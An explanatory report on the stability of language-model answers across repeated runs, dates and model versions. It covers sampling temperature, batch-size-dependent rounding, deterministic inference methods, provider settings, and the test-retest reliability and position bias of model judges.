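# Stability of AI answers over time, sampling runs and model versions

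## What it means for an AI's answer to be stable

The stability of an AI model's answers is how consistently it gives the same answer when asked the same question again. The subject mainly concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which generate each answer anew instead of looking it up. An answer may change because the model picks its words partly at random, because of small numerical effects in the computers that run it, or because the company behind it has changed something. People ask these systems medical and legal questions without being able to check the answers, and asking again is one of the few tests available to them.

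Suppose a tenant has moved out and the landlord is keeping the deposit to pay for repainting. The tenant asks a chatbot whether the landlord may do so, and the answer is no. An hour later, the tenant asks the same question in a new conversation and gets the same answer. A month later, after the company has released a new model, the tenant asks again and the answer is yes. The tenant is not a lawyer and cannot check any of the three answers. The yes may correct an old mistake or be a new one. It may also be due to chance, since perhaps one attempt in ten would have produced a yes on the first day too.

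Reading an answer closely may not reveal that it is unstable. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked several models hard questions from US appeals cases, putting each question to each model twenty times. A legal expert then read pairs of answers in which the same model had found for one party and then for the other. The expert found no unsound legal analysis in any of them. The answers differed in the weight they gave to the competing arguments.

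### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. If the reply so far reads "The landlord", the model might give "may" a probability of 0.40 and "cannot" 0.35, and spread the remainder over thousands of other tokens. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the pick as a weighted random draw, with a setting called temperature controlling how random the draw is. Each pick affects the probabilities of later tokens, so a small early difference can grow. If the software picks "cannot", for example, the reply will most likely go on to explain why the landlord cannot do something.

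A model and a question therefore together determine the probability of each possible answer. The tenant sees one answer sampled from those possibilities, rather than a single stored answer.

A lot of other software sits between the tenant and the model. The provider, the company that runs the model, offers it through products: a public chatbot and usually an API, which lets other companies' software send in questions. The product puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the tenant does not normally see, before the tenant's question. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) also lists classifiers that can screen inputs and outputs, retrieval components that look up documents, and routing policies that decide which model handles a request. A change to any of these can change the answer even when the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, stay the same.

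### Another run, another date, another version

A run is one independent generation of an answer to a prompt, with no memory of earlier attempts. The tenant's fresh conversation matters because in the old one, the model's input would have included its first answer. A service may also store its replies and send the stored copy when an identical question comes in. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns researchers about this caching, since a stored copy is not a second run.

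Repeating a question later under the same model name is a different test, because the name may no longer point to the same model. A snapshot is a version of a model that the provider promises not to change. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot. For example, OpenAI offers developers the alias "chat-latest", which points to a model in use in ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists new snapshots behind that alias in May, June and August 2026.

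The form of a model's name doesn't show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes "claude-sonnet-4-5" as an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, and "claude-sonnet-4-6" as a fixed snapshot. A snapshot guarantees only that the model's weights and configuration stay the same. Anthropic notes that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a model can change, occasionally with minor effects on its behavior.

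Chatbot users have less information than developers about which model version is answering them. A person who asked ChatGPT a question in June 2026 and again in August was using the same product under the same name, but on July 9 OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced the rollout of a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such notes name the model family, but none of the seven providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample that run both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated snapshot serves the chatbot at a given time.

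Comparing versions means putting the same question to two snapshots, usually those from before and after an update. Twenty identical answers from the old model are evidence only about that model. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), discussing psychological tests on language models, says that reliability evidence "expires with each new version".

Laboratories make similar distinctions. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility*, a teaching page from a French graduate school, applies the term "repeatability" to measurements repeated by the same operators with the same equipment over a short time. "Intermediate precision" covers repetition over a long time, during which calibrations, operators or measuring systems may change. Running a model again is close to repeatability, and using the same model name at a later date is close to intermediate precision. The comparison is weaker for a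 new version, because the instrument itself has been replaced.

The tenant asked the third question in a new run, on a later date, and probably of a new model version. One changed answer is not enough to tell which of these differences caused the change.

In this report, stability means the consistency of answers to an unchanged question. Rewording the question is a separate matter. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two cases with terms from psychological testing. Test-retest reliability is consistency across separate runs of the same prompt, and parallel-forms reliability is consistency across differently worded prompts that should produce the same result. The terminology is not settled. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), a study of health questions, "reproducibility" refers to consistency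 across rewordings, not across dates or versions.

### Identical text, same meaning, same verdict

Whether two answers count as the same depends on how strictly one compares them. Suppose the tenant's first answer was "No. Faded paint is ordinary wear and tear, so the landlord has to return the deposit," and the second was "The landlord cannot keep the money because they missed the deadline for sending you a list of deductions." The wording and reasons differ, but the verdict is the same. If the second answer had only reworded the point about faded paint, the two would also have matched in meaning.

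Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measure stability in two ways. The stricter score is the share of questions on which every run produces the same string of characters. The looser score is the share on which every run chooses the same option, so "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" count as equal. A set of runs can therefore score 100% on the looser measure and zero on the stricter one. A human reader would hardly notice the differences in wording, but software that expects a fixed format might fail.

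Verdicts are easy to count when there are few options. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how training data shape what models know, takes eleven answers to each multiple-choice question and reports the share that went to the most frequent option, whether or not that option is right. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme do the same with two options. If 14 of 20 runs favor one party and 6 the other, the question's stability is 70%. With two options the figure cannot fall below 50%, so 70% is less impressive than it sounds. If the true split is 70 to 30, a person who asks twice gets conflicting verdicts 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Two coin tosses agree half the time by chance, so researchers often correct agreement figures for chance.

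It is harder to determine whether two answers mean the same thing, and researchers have tried several tests. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) tests for entailment, meaning whether one answer follows from another, and counts a question as consistently answered if the score for pairs among ten runs exceeds 0.5.

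Any such cutoff allows differences that matter to someone. The same study describes two runs of Gemini 3.1 on a question about file permissions in Linux. The answers agreed on the default settings and both scored highly for quality, but only one recommended stricter settings for private data. A user who saw only the other answer would have left those files more open. Much everyday advice likewise has no single verdict to extract, so comparing the meaning of the answers is the best one can do.

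### The change rate

The change rate, which machine learning researchers also call churn, is the share of questions on which two runs, or two versions, give different answers. *Launch and Iterate*, a 2016 paper by Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues on simpler systems that sort items into classes, shows that an accuracy score reveals little about this rate. Suppose the old version answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the new one answers 91. The new version may have kept every right answer and corrected one mistake, for a change rate of 1%. Or it may have corrected all ten old mistakes and made nine new ones, for a change rate of 19%. Accuracy rises by one point in both cases, but in the second a user has a good chance of running into a change, and nearly half of the changes are for the worse.

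Calculating a change rate requires only two sets of answers, with no answer key. But the rate combines corrections (wrong before, right now), regressions (right before, wrong now) and, where more than two answers are possible, changes from one wrong answer to another.

It also picks up the ordinary variation between runs. Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, deal with this by asking every question twice on each side of an update. In that study the update was to the collection of documents a system searches, but the method carries over to a change of model:

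excess change = disagreement across the update − average disagreement between repeats on the same side

If 20% of answers differ across an update and 12% differ between two runs with nothing changed, only 8 percentage points can be attributed to the update. For a single question, the clearest sign that the update changed the answer is that two answers from before it match each other, two from after it match each other, and the two pairs differ. Ning and Li call this a stable flip, and add that "stable" here does not mean that the answers are identical word for word, confident or correct.

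In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) adapts a method that clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has really improved. Each model version answers each question ten times. A question counts as changed only if its share of right answers shifts by more than 1.96 times the standard error of the difference, which measures how far the share might move through run-to-run noise alone. This method shows both the direction and the size of a change, but it requires knowing which answers are right. The tenant could carry out a small version of Ning and Li's comparison with some patience, but not of Cacioli's.

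### Reliability and validity

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy shows 72 every time a 70-kilo person steps on it. In measurement terms, the scale is reliable because it gives the same reading each time, but its readings are not valid because they do not match the person's weight. Navarro and Foxcroft, in an open statistics textbook, make the same point with a person who holds a sack of potatoes while weighing themselves. Repeated weighing will not reveal the error, and a second scale from the same factory may have it too.

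A language model can give stable answers that are wrong. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) cautions against taking low variability for correctness, because a model may misread a restrictive phrase the same way on every run, or repeatedly settle on a plausible but wrong reading of an ambiguous question. Variable answers can also be more accurate than stable ones, just as a scale that reads between 69 and 71 kilos for a 70-kilo person is more accurate than one that always reads 72. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026), which has models repeatedly rank statements about values, treats stability across repeats as reliability and, separately, resemblance to human rankings as validity.

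For the tenant, conflicting answers are easier to interpret than matching ones. If the question has exactly one right answer, a yes and a no cannot both be right, though the conflict doesn't show which one is wrong. This may not hold over longer periods, because the law may have changed between the two answers. In that case, an answer that stayed the same would now be wrong.

Agreement is harder to interpret. When nobody can check the truth, its value as evidence depends on how often the model repeats right answers compared with wrong ones. Suppose right answers come back on a second run 90% of the time and wrong ones 60% of the time. A repeat then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 1.5, which turns an even chance into 60%. If wrong answers come back just as often as right ones, the multiplier is 1, and a tenant who gets the same answer twice about a deposit has learned nothing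 more about whether it is right.

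## Why one model gives different answers to the same question

A model can give different answers to the same question even if its weights never change. By design, the software usually picks each token at random from the model's probabilities. Those probabilities also shift slightly with server load, so answers can differ even with the randomness switched off. Both effects occur in systems that are working as intended, but faults in compilers or request routing can also change answers.

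### Temperature

For every token in its vocabulary, the model computes a score, or logit. The software turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the scaled scores, which makes the highest-scoring token more likely. Halving the temperature squares the ratio of any two tokens' probabilities.

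Suppose the model has got as far as "The landlord" in its reply to the tenant, and the next token can only be "may" (keep the deposit), "cannot" (keep it) or "must" (return it).

| Next token | Score | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| may | 1.00 | 40% | 46% | 100% |
| cannot | 0.87 | 35% | 36% | 0% |
| must | 0.53 | 25% | 18% | 0% |

At temperature 1, the exponentials of the three scores are 2.72, 2.39 and 1.70. They add up to about 6.80, so the probability of "may" is 2.72 / 6.80, or 40%. At temperature 0.5, the scores double before the software takes exponentials, which gives 7.39, 5.70 and 2.89, and the probability of "may" rises to 46%.

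At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and takes the token with the highest score. Researchers call this greedy decoding. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that if two tokens tie exactly, SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, takes the one that comes first in the vocabulary.

At temperatures above 0, the software draws tokens using pseudo-random numbers, which it computes from a starting value called a seed. The same seed reproduces the same draw if the probabilities are also the same. Developers can also restrict which tokens can be drawn. The top_k setting keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top_p keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

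Temperature strongly affects how often the wording changes. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent the same prompts 20 or 30 times to two small models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. At temperature 0, the number of distinct texts fell to 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama. In a set of 30 runs, that would be about seven texts for GPT-4o mini and three for Llama, compared with one for a fully deterministic system.

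### Rounding errors that depend on order

The variation that remains at temperature 0 begins with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and round the result of each addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains this with a format that keeps three digits. In that format, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250 because the format can't hold the last two digits of 1253.4.

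Rounding makes the order of addition matter. In the same three-digit format, adding 1000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1000, because 1000 + 4 is 1004, which rounds to 1000, and the same happens with the second 4. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 is 1008, which rounds to 1010. The two totals differ by 10, and neither is exact.

Language models often run in a binary format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, adding the two small numbers together first gives a total of about 1.008, while adding them to 1 one after the other gives exactly 1. In FP32, which has twice as many bits, both orders give the same result.

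Each of the model's scores depends on many such sums, and small differences can arise in any of them. If the additions always happened in the same order, the errors would be the same every time and wouldn't affect repeatability.

### How a busy server changes the order

Some operations on a graphics processor, or GPU, add numbers in whatever order its parallel cores finish, but a model generating text does not normally use them. Thinking Machines Lab therefore disputes the popular explanation that the order of additions changes because the cores finish in an unpredictable sequence. It quotes and rejects the account of Yuan and colleagues, who attribute the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads. The lab's article describes a test in which a GPU multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times, and every result is identical to the last bit. Gond and colleagues, who work at Microsoft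 Research and the University of Washington, agree that models generating text do not normally use the operations whose order varies.

The number of requests the server handles together does vary. GPUs work more efficiently on many requests at once, so providers group them into batches, and a busier server has larger batches. The programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up the work differently depending on the batch size. A large batch provides enough work to give each core whole sums to do, but a small one would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each long sum among several cores and add up their partial results.

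If every sum is rounded to three significant digits, one core that adds 1000 + 4 + 4 in sequence gets 1000. But if one core holds the 1000 while another adds the two fours, combining their results gives 1010.

The tenant's question may therefore go through slightly different arithmetic at noon and at three in the morning. Only the amount of work in the batch affects the arithmetic, because the numbers from other people's questions never enter the tenant's sums. An engineer who could replay exactly the same set of requests would get identical outputs, and in that sense the server is deterministic. But individual users cannot control or see what else is in the batch.

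Most of these differences don't change the text because the leading token is far enough ahead, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. In one pair of runs that Yuan and colleagues examined, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in the first run. In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. With ordinary sampling, this shift would have changed the chance of each word by about three percentage points. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so the output changed from "know" to "have" even though "have" led by only 0.01 percentage points.

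From then on, the model computes each token from a different text. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then repeated them at six per second so that the server grouped them into batches. The two versions of each answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. Once they differed by one token, though, they rarely matched again for long. This comparison goes position by position, so one extra word misaligns everything after it, even if the content stays the same.

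### A thousand runs at temperature 0

Thinking Machines Lab tested how much this matters with a large open model, Qwen3-235B. It ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would have matched less than 8% of the time.

All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both continuations are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. Because nearly all the runs were still identical after this first split, most of the 80 distinct texts must have diverged later. The experiment counted distinct texts but did not assess whether they gave readers different information.

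The lab then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant versions, which add up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 runs now produced the same text, which is good evidence for the lab's explanation that changes in batch size had caused the variation.

To make the kernels batch-invariant, the lab had to change matrix multiplication, normalization (a rescaling step) and attention, through which the model draws on earlier tokens. Attention was the hardest to change. An ordinary kernel might divide a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250, but use a different number of parts when the server is busier. The lab's version always uses parts of 256, with a shorter one at the end, so 1,000 tokens make three parts of 256 and one of 232 regardless of what else is in the batch.

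The fixed order slows inference because it rules out some of the ways kernels adapt to the load. In a test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, a server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests in its normal mode and 55 seconds in the first deterministic version. A better attention kernel cut that to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than normal. The lab had not put much effort into optimization, so these figures do not show the smallest possible slowdown.

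### Reasoning models and numerical precision

A reasoning model writes a long chain of working before it answers, which gives near-ties more chances to occur. Yuan and colleagues studied two reasoning models and two ordinary ones, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at temperature 0. They ran each model in all 12 combinations of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes, keeping everything else the same.

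The largest effect on accuracy was in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, on problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 configurations in BF16, but did not vary in FP32. However, the test has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was about 1 point.

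The texts varied much more than the scores. In BF16, at least two of the 12 configurations produced different texts for more than 90% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Many of the differing solutions evidently reached equally good answers, though some answers that became correct may have offset others that became wrong.

Response length also varied more in the reasoning model. On the AIME problems, its token count had an average standard deviation of about 9,200, compared with 211 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model. Some of this difference reflects the token limits, which were 32,768 for reasoning models and 2,048 for ordinary ones. The researchers also found that in reasoning models, the two most likely next tokens often had very similar probabilities.

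With random sampling, the pattern was less clear. Lower precision usually made average scores vary more across configurations, but on AIME, with 64 runs per problem, the average score of the DeepSeek model based on Qwen varied more in FP32 than in BF16. The researchers attributed this to noise from the small number of problems.

Running everything in FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each one to FP32 just before using it. LayerCast used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of the texts diverged.

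Higher precision makes flipped tokens rare across all the configurations in the study, but it cannot rule them out. Batch-invariant kernels rule out flips caused by server load, as long as the hardware and software stay the same. Thinking Machines Lab notes that another type of GPU or another version of the software may give a different result, which would then repeat just as reliably. A provider that spreads requests over several kinds of GPU would therefore need more than batch-invariant kernels to give every user the same text.

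### A cheaper route to identical answers

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang that builds on Thinking Machines Lab's kernels. Gond and colleagues found that when the server had a large backlog of requests, this mode reduced the number of tokens processed per second by 24% to 36%, depending on the workload.

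Deterministic mode also slows down requests that don't need it. In one test, a server produced 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, all of them had to use the slower kernels, and the total fell to 415 tokens per second.

LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues built, lets the server work at full speed and checks the result afterward. It relies on the observation that flipped tokens are rare. For a request that needs a deterministic answer, it works as follows:

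1. The server generates a group of tokens, for example 32, in the normal way, in whatever batch happens to be running.
2. A verifier puts those tokens through the same model again in a single pass. It always processes the same number of tokens at once, adding dummy tokens if there are too few, so the kernels add in the same order every time.
3. If the verifier arrives at the same tokens, the server releases them to the user.
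4. If they differ at some point, the server keeps the tokens before the mismatch, takes the verifier's token at that position, discards the rest and continues from there.

The verifier's intermediate results also replace those from the fast pass, because small errors in the fast pass's results could affect later tokens. Checking is fast because the verifier already has the tokens and can process them in parallel, whereas generation produces them one at a time. In a test with thousands of requests, more than half never needed the fourth step.

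When one request in 11 had to be deterministic, the server produced 911 tokens per second, close to its normal speed. Even when every request had to be deterministic, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's own deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the other. On the worst workload, it recomputed about 11% of tokens. All these results come from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, on one type of GPU. They show that producing identical answers need not slow such a system much, but they don't show how much it would slow a company's service running a much larger model on many kinds of hardware.

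LLM-42 leaves determinism off by default but allows it to be turned on for individual requests. Gond and colleagues argue that few tasks need it. Someone auditing a system or testing software wants to reproduce an output exactly, while a person asking for story ideas may prefer new ones.

### What users could control in 2026

Providers of commercial APIs have never guaranteed identical answers. In 2023 OpenAI introduced a seed setting, along with a "fingerprint" that identifies the system configuration behind the model. OpenAI says outputs will "mostly be identical" if the seed, the fingerprint and the other settings all match. Microsoft, which offers a similar setting, warns that some variation is not uncommon even when the seed and fingerprint match. In *Content generation parameters*, Google Cloud likewise promises only a "best effort" to give the same answer when the seed is fixed.

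A seed fixes the random numbers, but server load can still change the probabilities to which the software applies them, so the same seed can still produce different answers. OpenAI may also be phasing out seeds. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user reports that OpenAI has deprecated the setting in its older Chat Completions interface and that the newer Responses interface lacks it.

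During 2026, the main providers also withdrew the temperature setting from many of their newer models:

- OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top_p from their requests unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer that option, though GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do. The same rule applies to log probabilities, which outsiders can use to monitor a model for changes.
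- Google ignores temperature, top_p and top_k from Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite onward, and plans to reject requests that contain them in future generations. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* repeats the instruction to remove them.
- Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* warn that each of the three settings can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, which came out in October. A note from November implies that the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists the settings as unsupported from Claude Opus 4.7.

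Google advises developers who want more determinism to write explicit rules into the system instruction. This may well make answers more alike, because clear rules can raise the probability of one kind of answer. But changing the prompt does not turn off random sampling or make the arithmetic run in a fixed order.

Developers cannot choose greedy decoding on models without a temperature setting. Those who need exact repeats can run an open model on their own hardware, using either SGLang's deterministic mode or the batch-invariant kernels that Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated with vLLM, a program similar to SGLang. The tenant using a public chatbot has none of these options.

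### What a deterministic answer leaves open

A deterministic system may keep repeating a verdict that would appear in only a minority of sampled runs. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) takes the most probable token at each step, which need not lead to the most probable verdict. In the three-token example, "cannot" and "must" both lead to a no. If the first word settles the verdict, the tenant gets a no in 60% of runs at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the first word is always "may", so the tenant always gets a yes.

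Using a fixed seed at temperature 1 doesn't solve the problem. About four in ten seeds would produce a yes, and a service using one of them would give the tenant that answer on every attempt. In either case, the system repeats one of the model's possible answers for reasons unrelated to housing law.

A deterministic system also gives the tenant the same answer every time, right or wrong, so asking again reveals nothing. With random sampling, ten fresh attempts would probably produce some of each verdict, which would at least show that the question is a close one for the model.

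The repeatability also holds only for identical input. Nicholson tested small changes to the prompts, such as swapping in synonyms, at temperature 0. The number of distinct texts, as a share of runs, rose from 24% to 57% for GPT-4o mini and from 9% to 27% for Llama. These counts include harmless differences in phrasing, so they don't measure how often the substance changed. Neither system was fully deterministic to begin with, but rewording can change a deterministic system's answers too. "Can my landlord keep the deposit?" and "Is my landlord allowed to keep the deposit?" are different inputs and produce different scores, so a deterministic system could answer yes to the first and no to the second every time.

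## How consistently models repeat their own judgments

Most of the evidence on how often a model changes its verdict comes from models used as raters. Researchers and companies use language models to grade essays, pick the better of two chatbot answers and check whether a text breaks a rule, because human raters are slower and cost more. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. A judge returns a label or a score, so it is easy to run it again on the same items and count how often the verdict changes, which a count of distinct texts doesn't show. The tenant who asks about the deposit also wants a verdict, but gives the model no grading criteria.

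### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two runs give the same verdict. It can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the others. Suppose a model reads 100 deposit disputes twice and labels each landlord's deduction lawful or unlawful:

| | Run 2: lawful | Run 2: unlawful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: lawful | 88 | 5 | 93 |
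| Run 1: unlawful | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

The two runs agree on 90 of the 100 disputes, labeling 88 deductions lawful and 2 unlawful. But each run labels 93% of the deductions lawful. If two runs assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would choose "lawful" in 86.5% of disputes (0.93 × 0.93) and "unlawful" in 0.5% (0.07 × 0.07), so they would agree on 87% by chance.

Cohen's kappa measures how far the agreement exceeds this chance level:

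κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or 0.23. It is low because "unlawful" verdicts were rare. Only 12 deductions received that verdict from at least one run, and only two received it from both. If the verdicts had split evenly, with both runs answering "lawful" in 45 disputes and "unlawful" in another 45, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

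Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. For two runs and unordered labels, alpha is almost the same as kappa (0.24 in the example). Unlike kappa, alpha can handle three or more runs and missing answers. It can also count large disagreements more heavily than small ones, so that on a scale from 1 to 5, a 3 followed by a 4 lowers alpha less than a 1 followed by a 5. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give 0.8 as the commonly accepted threshold for good agreement.

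### Judges that repeat a bias

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 model judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments at temperature 0. Its sources included MT-Bench, which contains 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers that human experts had compared, and JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 items on which one answer is objectively correct. For 16 of the judges, the researchers repeated each comparison three to five times with caching off. Test-retest reliability averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, well above the usual threshold.

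The researchers also showed the judges each pair in both orders. A judge that responded only to the content would then choose the first answer half the time. Position bias measures how far a judge's actual rate is from half. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had the highest test-retest reliability of the 16 judges, at 0.992, and the strongest position bias of all 21, at 0.192. For a judge that always names a winner, a bias of that size means one position wins about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a milder version of the same pattern, with a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125.

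Repeating the same comparison cannot reveal position bias, the tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears. A judge that always chose the first answer would have perfect test-retest reliability even if the answers were blank. Swapping the order of the answers reveals the bias, so Norman and colleagues advise checking for it whenever test-retest reliability exceeds 0.95.

The results described as a "consistency-bias paradox" don't show that more consistent judges are generally more biased. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a reliability of 0.977 and a bias of only 0.038. Gemini and Qwen 3 8B repeated their own judgments almost equally well, but Gemini was far more accurate on JudgeBench, where its verdicts agreed with the correct labels at a kappa of 0.84, compared with 0.29 for Qwen.

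Chance correction also matters when researchers compare a judge with people. On MT-Bench, a judge that matches the human experts 85% of the time has a kappa of about 0.48. Chance agreement can explain only part of this gap, though Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. If the three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie) were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The 85% figure leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie, which probably explains much of the remaining gap.

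Psychological questionnaires are another case of reliability without validity. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality that psychologists had designed for people. Rephrasing the items changed the answers little enough for the researchers to call the tests moderately reliable, although reversing the order of the answer options changed them more. They also gave the models practical tasks, such as writing reference letters for men and women or recommending neighborhoods to Black and white users. Models that scored as more sexist or racist on the questionnaires tended to show less of that bias in the tasks.

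### Why the reported levels differ

Haldar and Hockenmaier found much lower self-agreement, partly on the same benchmark. They ran three open models three times each with identical prompts and settings. On MT-Bench, alpha was 0.27 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.51 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen3-32B. Even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61% of the items. All three had higher self-agreement when judging whether a summary was factually consistent with its article, with alphas from 0.33 to 0.79.

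Temperature is the most obvious reason for the gap. Haldar and Hockenmaier left random sampling on in these runs, while Norman and colleagues used temperature 0. Norman's team cites earlier work in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1. Reasoning may also contribute, since two of Haldar and Hockenmaier's three judges are reasoning models, while Norman's team suppressed built-in reasoning. The two studies also used different models and prompts, so it is impossible to tell from them how much each factor contributed.

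Haldar and Hockenmaier report that turning sampling off made their judges less accurate, but the evidence for this is weak. On the summary task, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points compared with an average sampled run, which is no more than the ordinary spread between runs. Taking the majority verdict of three sampled runs had a clearer effect, raising accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

A model's consistency depends on the task, even when the model and settings stay the same. When DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B rated summaries from 1 to 5, they were fairly reliable on coherence and factual consistency but very unreliable on fluency. The effect in the deposit table may partly explain this. If almost every summary deserves the same fluency score, a few changed scores are enough to lower alpha.

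Some of the highest consistency figures come from yes-or-no questions at temperature 0. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested 12 models on questions such as whether a chatbot's reply was harmful. Each model judged 534 items five times with each of three prompts. Percent agreement was at least 95.5% for every combination of model and prompt. The researchers had chosen roughly equal numbers of positive and negative items, so correcting for chance makes little difference. With an even split of verdicts, 95.5% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.91.

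In that study, smaller models such as Gemma 2 9B were slightly more consistent than GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B, though all the models were within five points of perfect agreement. Biskupski and Kleber suggest that simpler models have less room to vary, or that larger ones keep more randomness at low temperatures. Server load might also explain the result for GPT-4o, but it is less plausible for Llama, which researchers can run on their own machines.

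Rating scales with more levels give a judge more ways to differ from its previous run. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna judge 82 pairs of a text and a grading criterion twice, mostly on scales with three to five levels, and it repeated 71 of its verdicts (87%). With so few items, the true rate could easily be seven points higher or lower. Luna runs at a fixed temperature of 1.0, so they could not repeat the test at 0. As more providers withdraw the temperature setting, results from temperature 0 become less representative of the judges people can use.

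### Cases near the decision boundary

The same paper shows which verdicts change. Rao and Callison-Burch mainly study a type of model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. They ran one such model, TypeSafe's Jev, five times on 819 pairs of a student's chemistry answer and a grading criterion. Jev estimates the probability that the answer meets the criterion, and the verdict is yes if the probability is at least 0.5.

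About 3% of the verdicts changed at least once in the five passes. As with near-tied tokens, the outcome changes only when a shift crosses the boundary, and all of these changes occurred where Jev's average probability was within 0.1 of the 0.5 boundary. The probabilities changed much more often. Depending on how the researchers phrased the question, only 4% to 36% of the items had exactly the same probability in all five passes.

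This explains how a judge can be noisy on nearly every item and still repeat 97% of its verdicts. It also explains some of the differences between benchmarks, since those with more borderline cases will produce more changed verdicts. But Perplexity's Decider, a similar model, returned identical verdicts and probabilities when the researchers reran a tenth of their texts a few minutes later.

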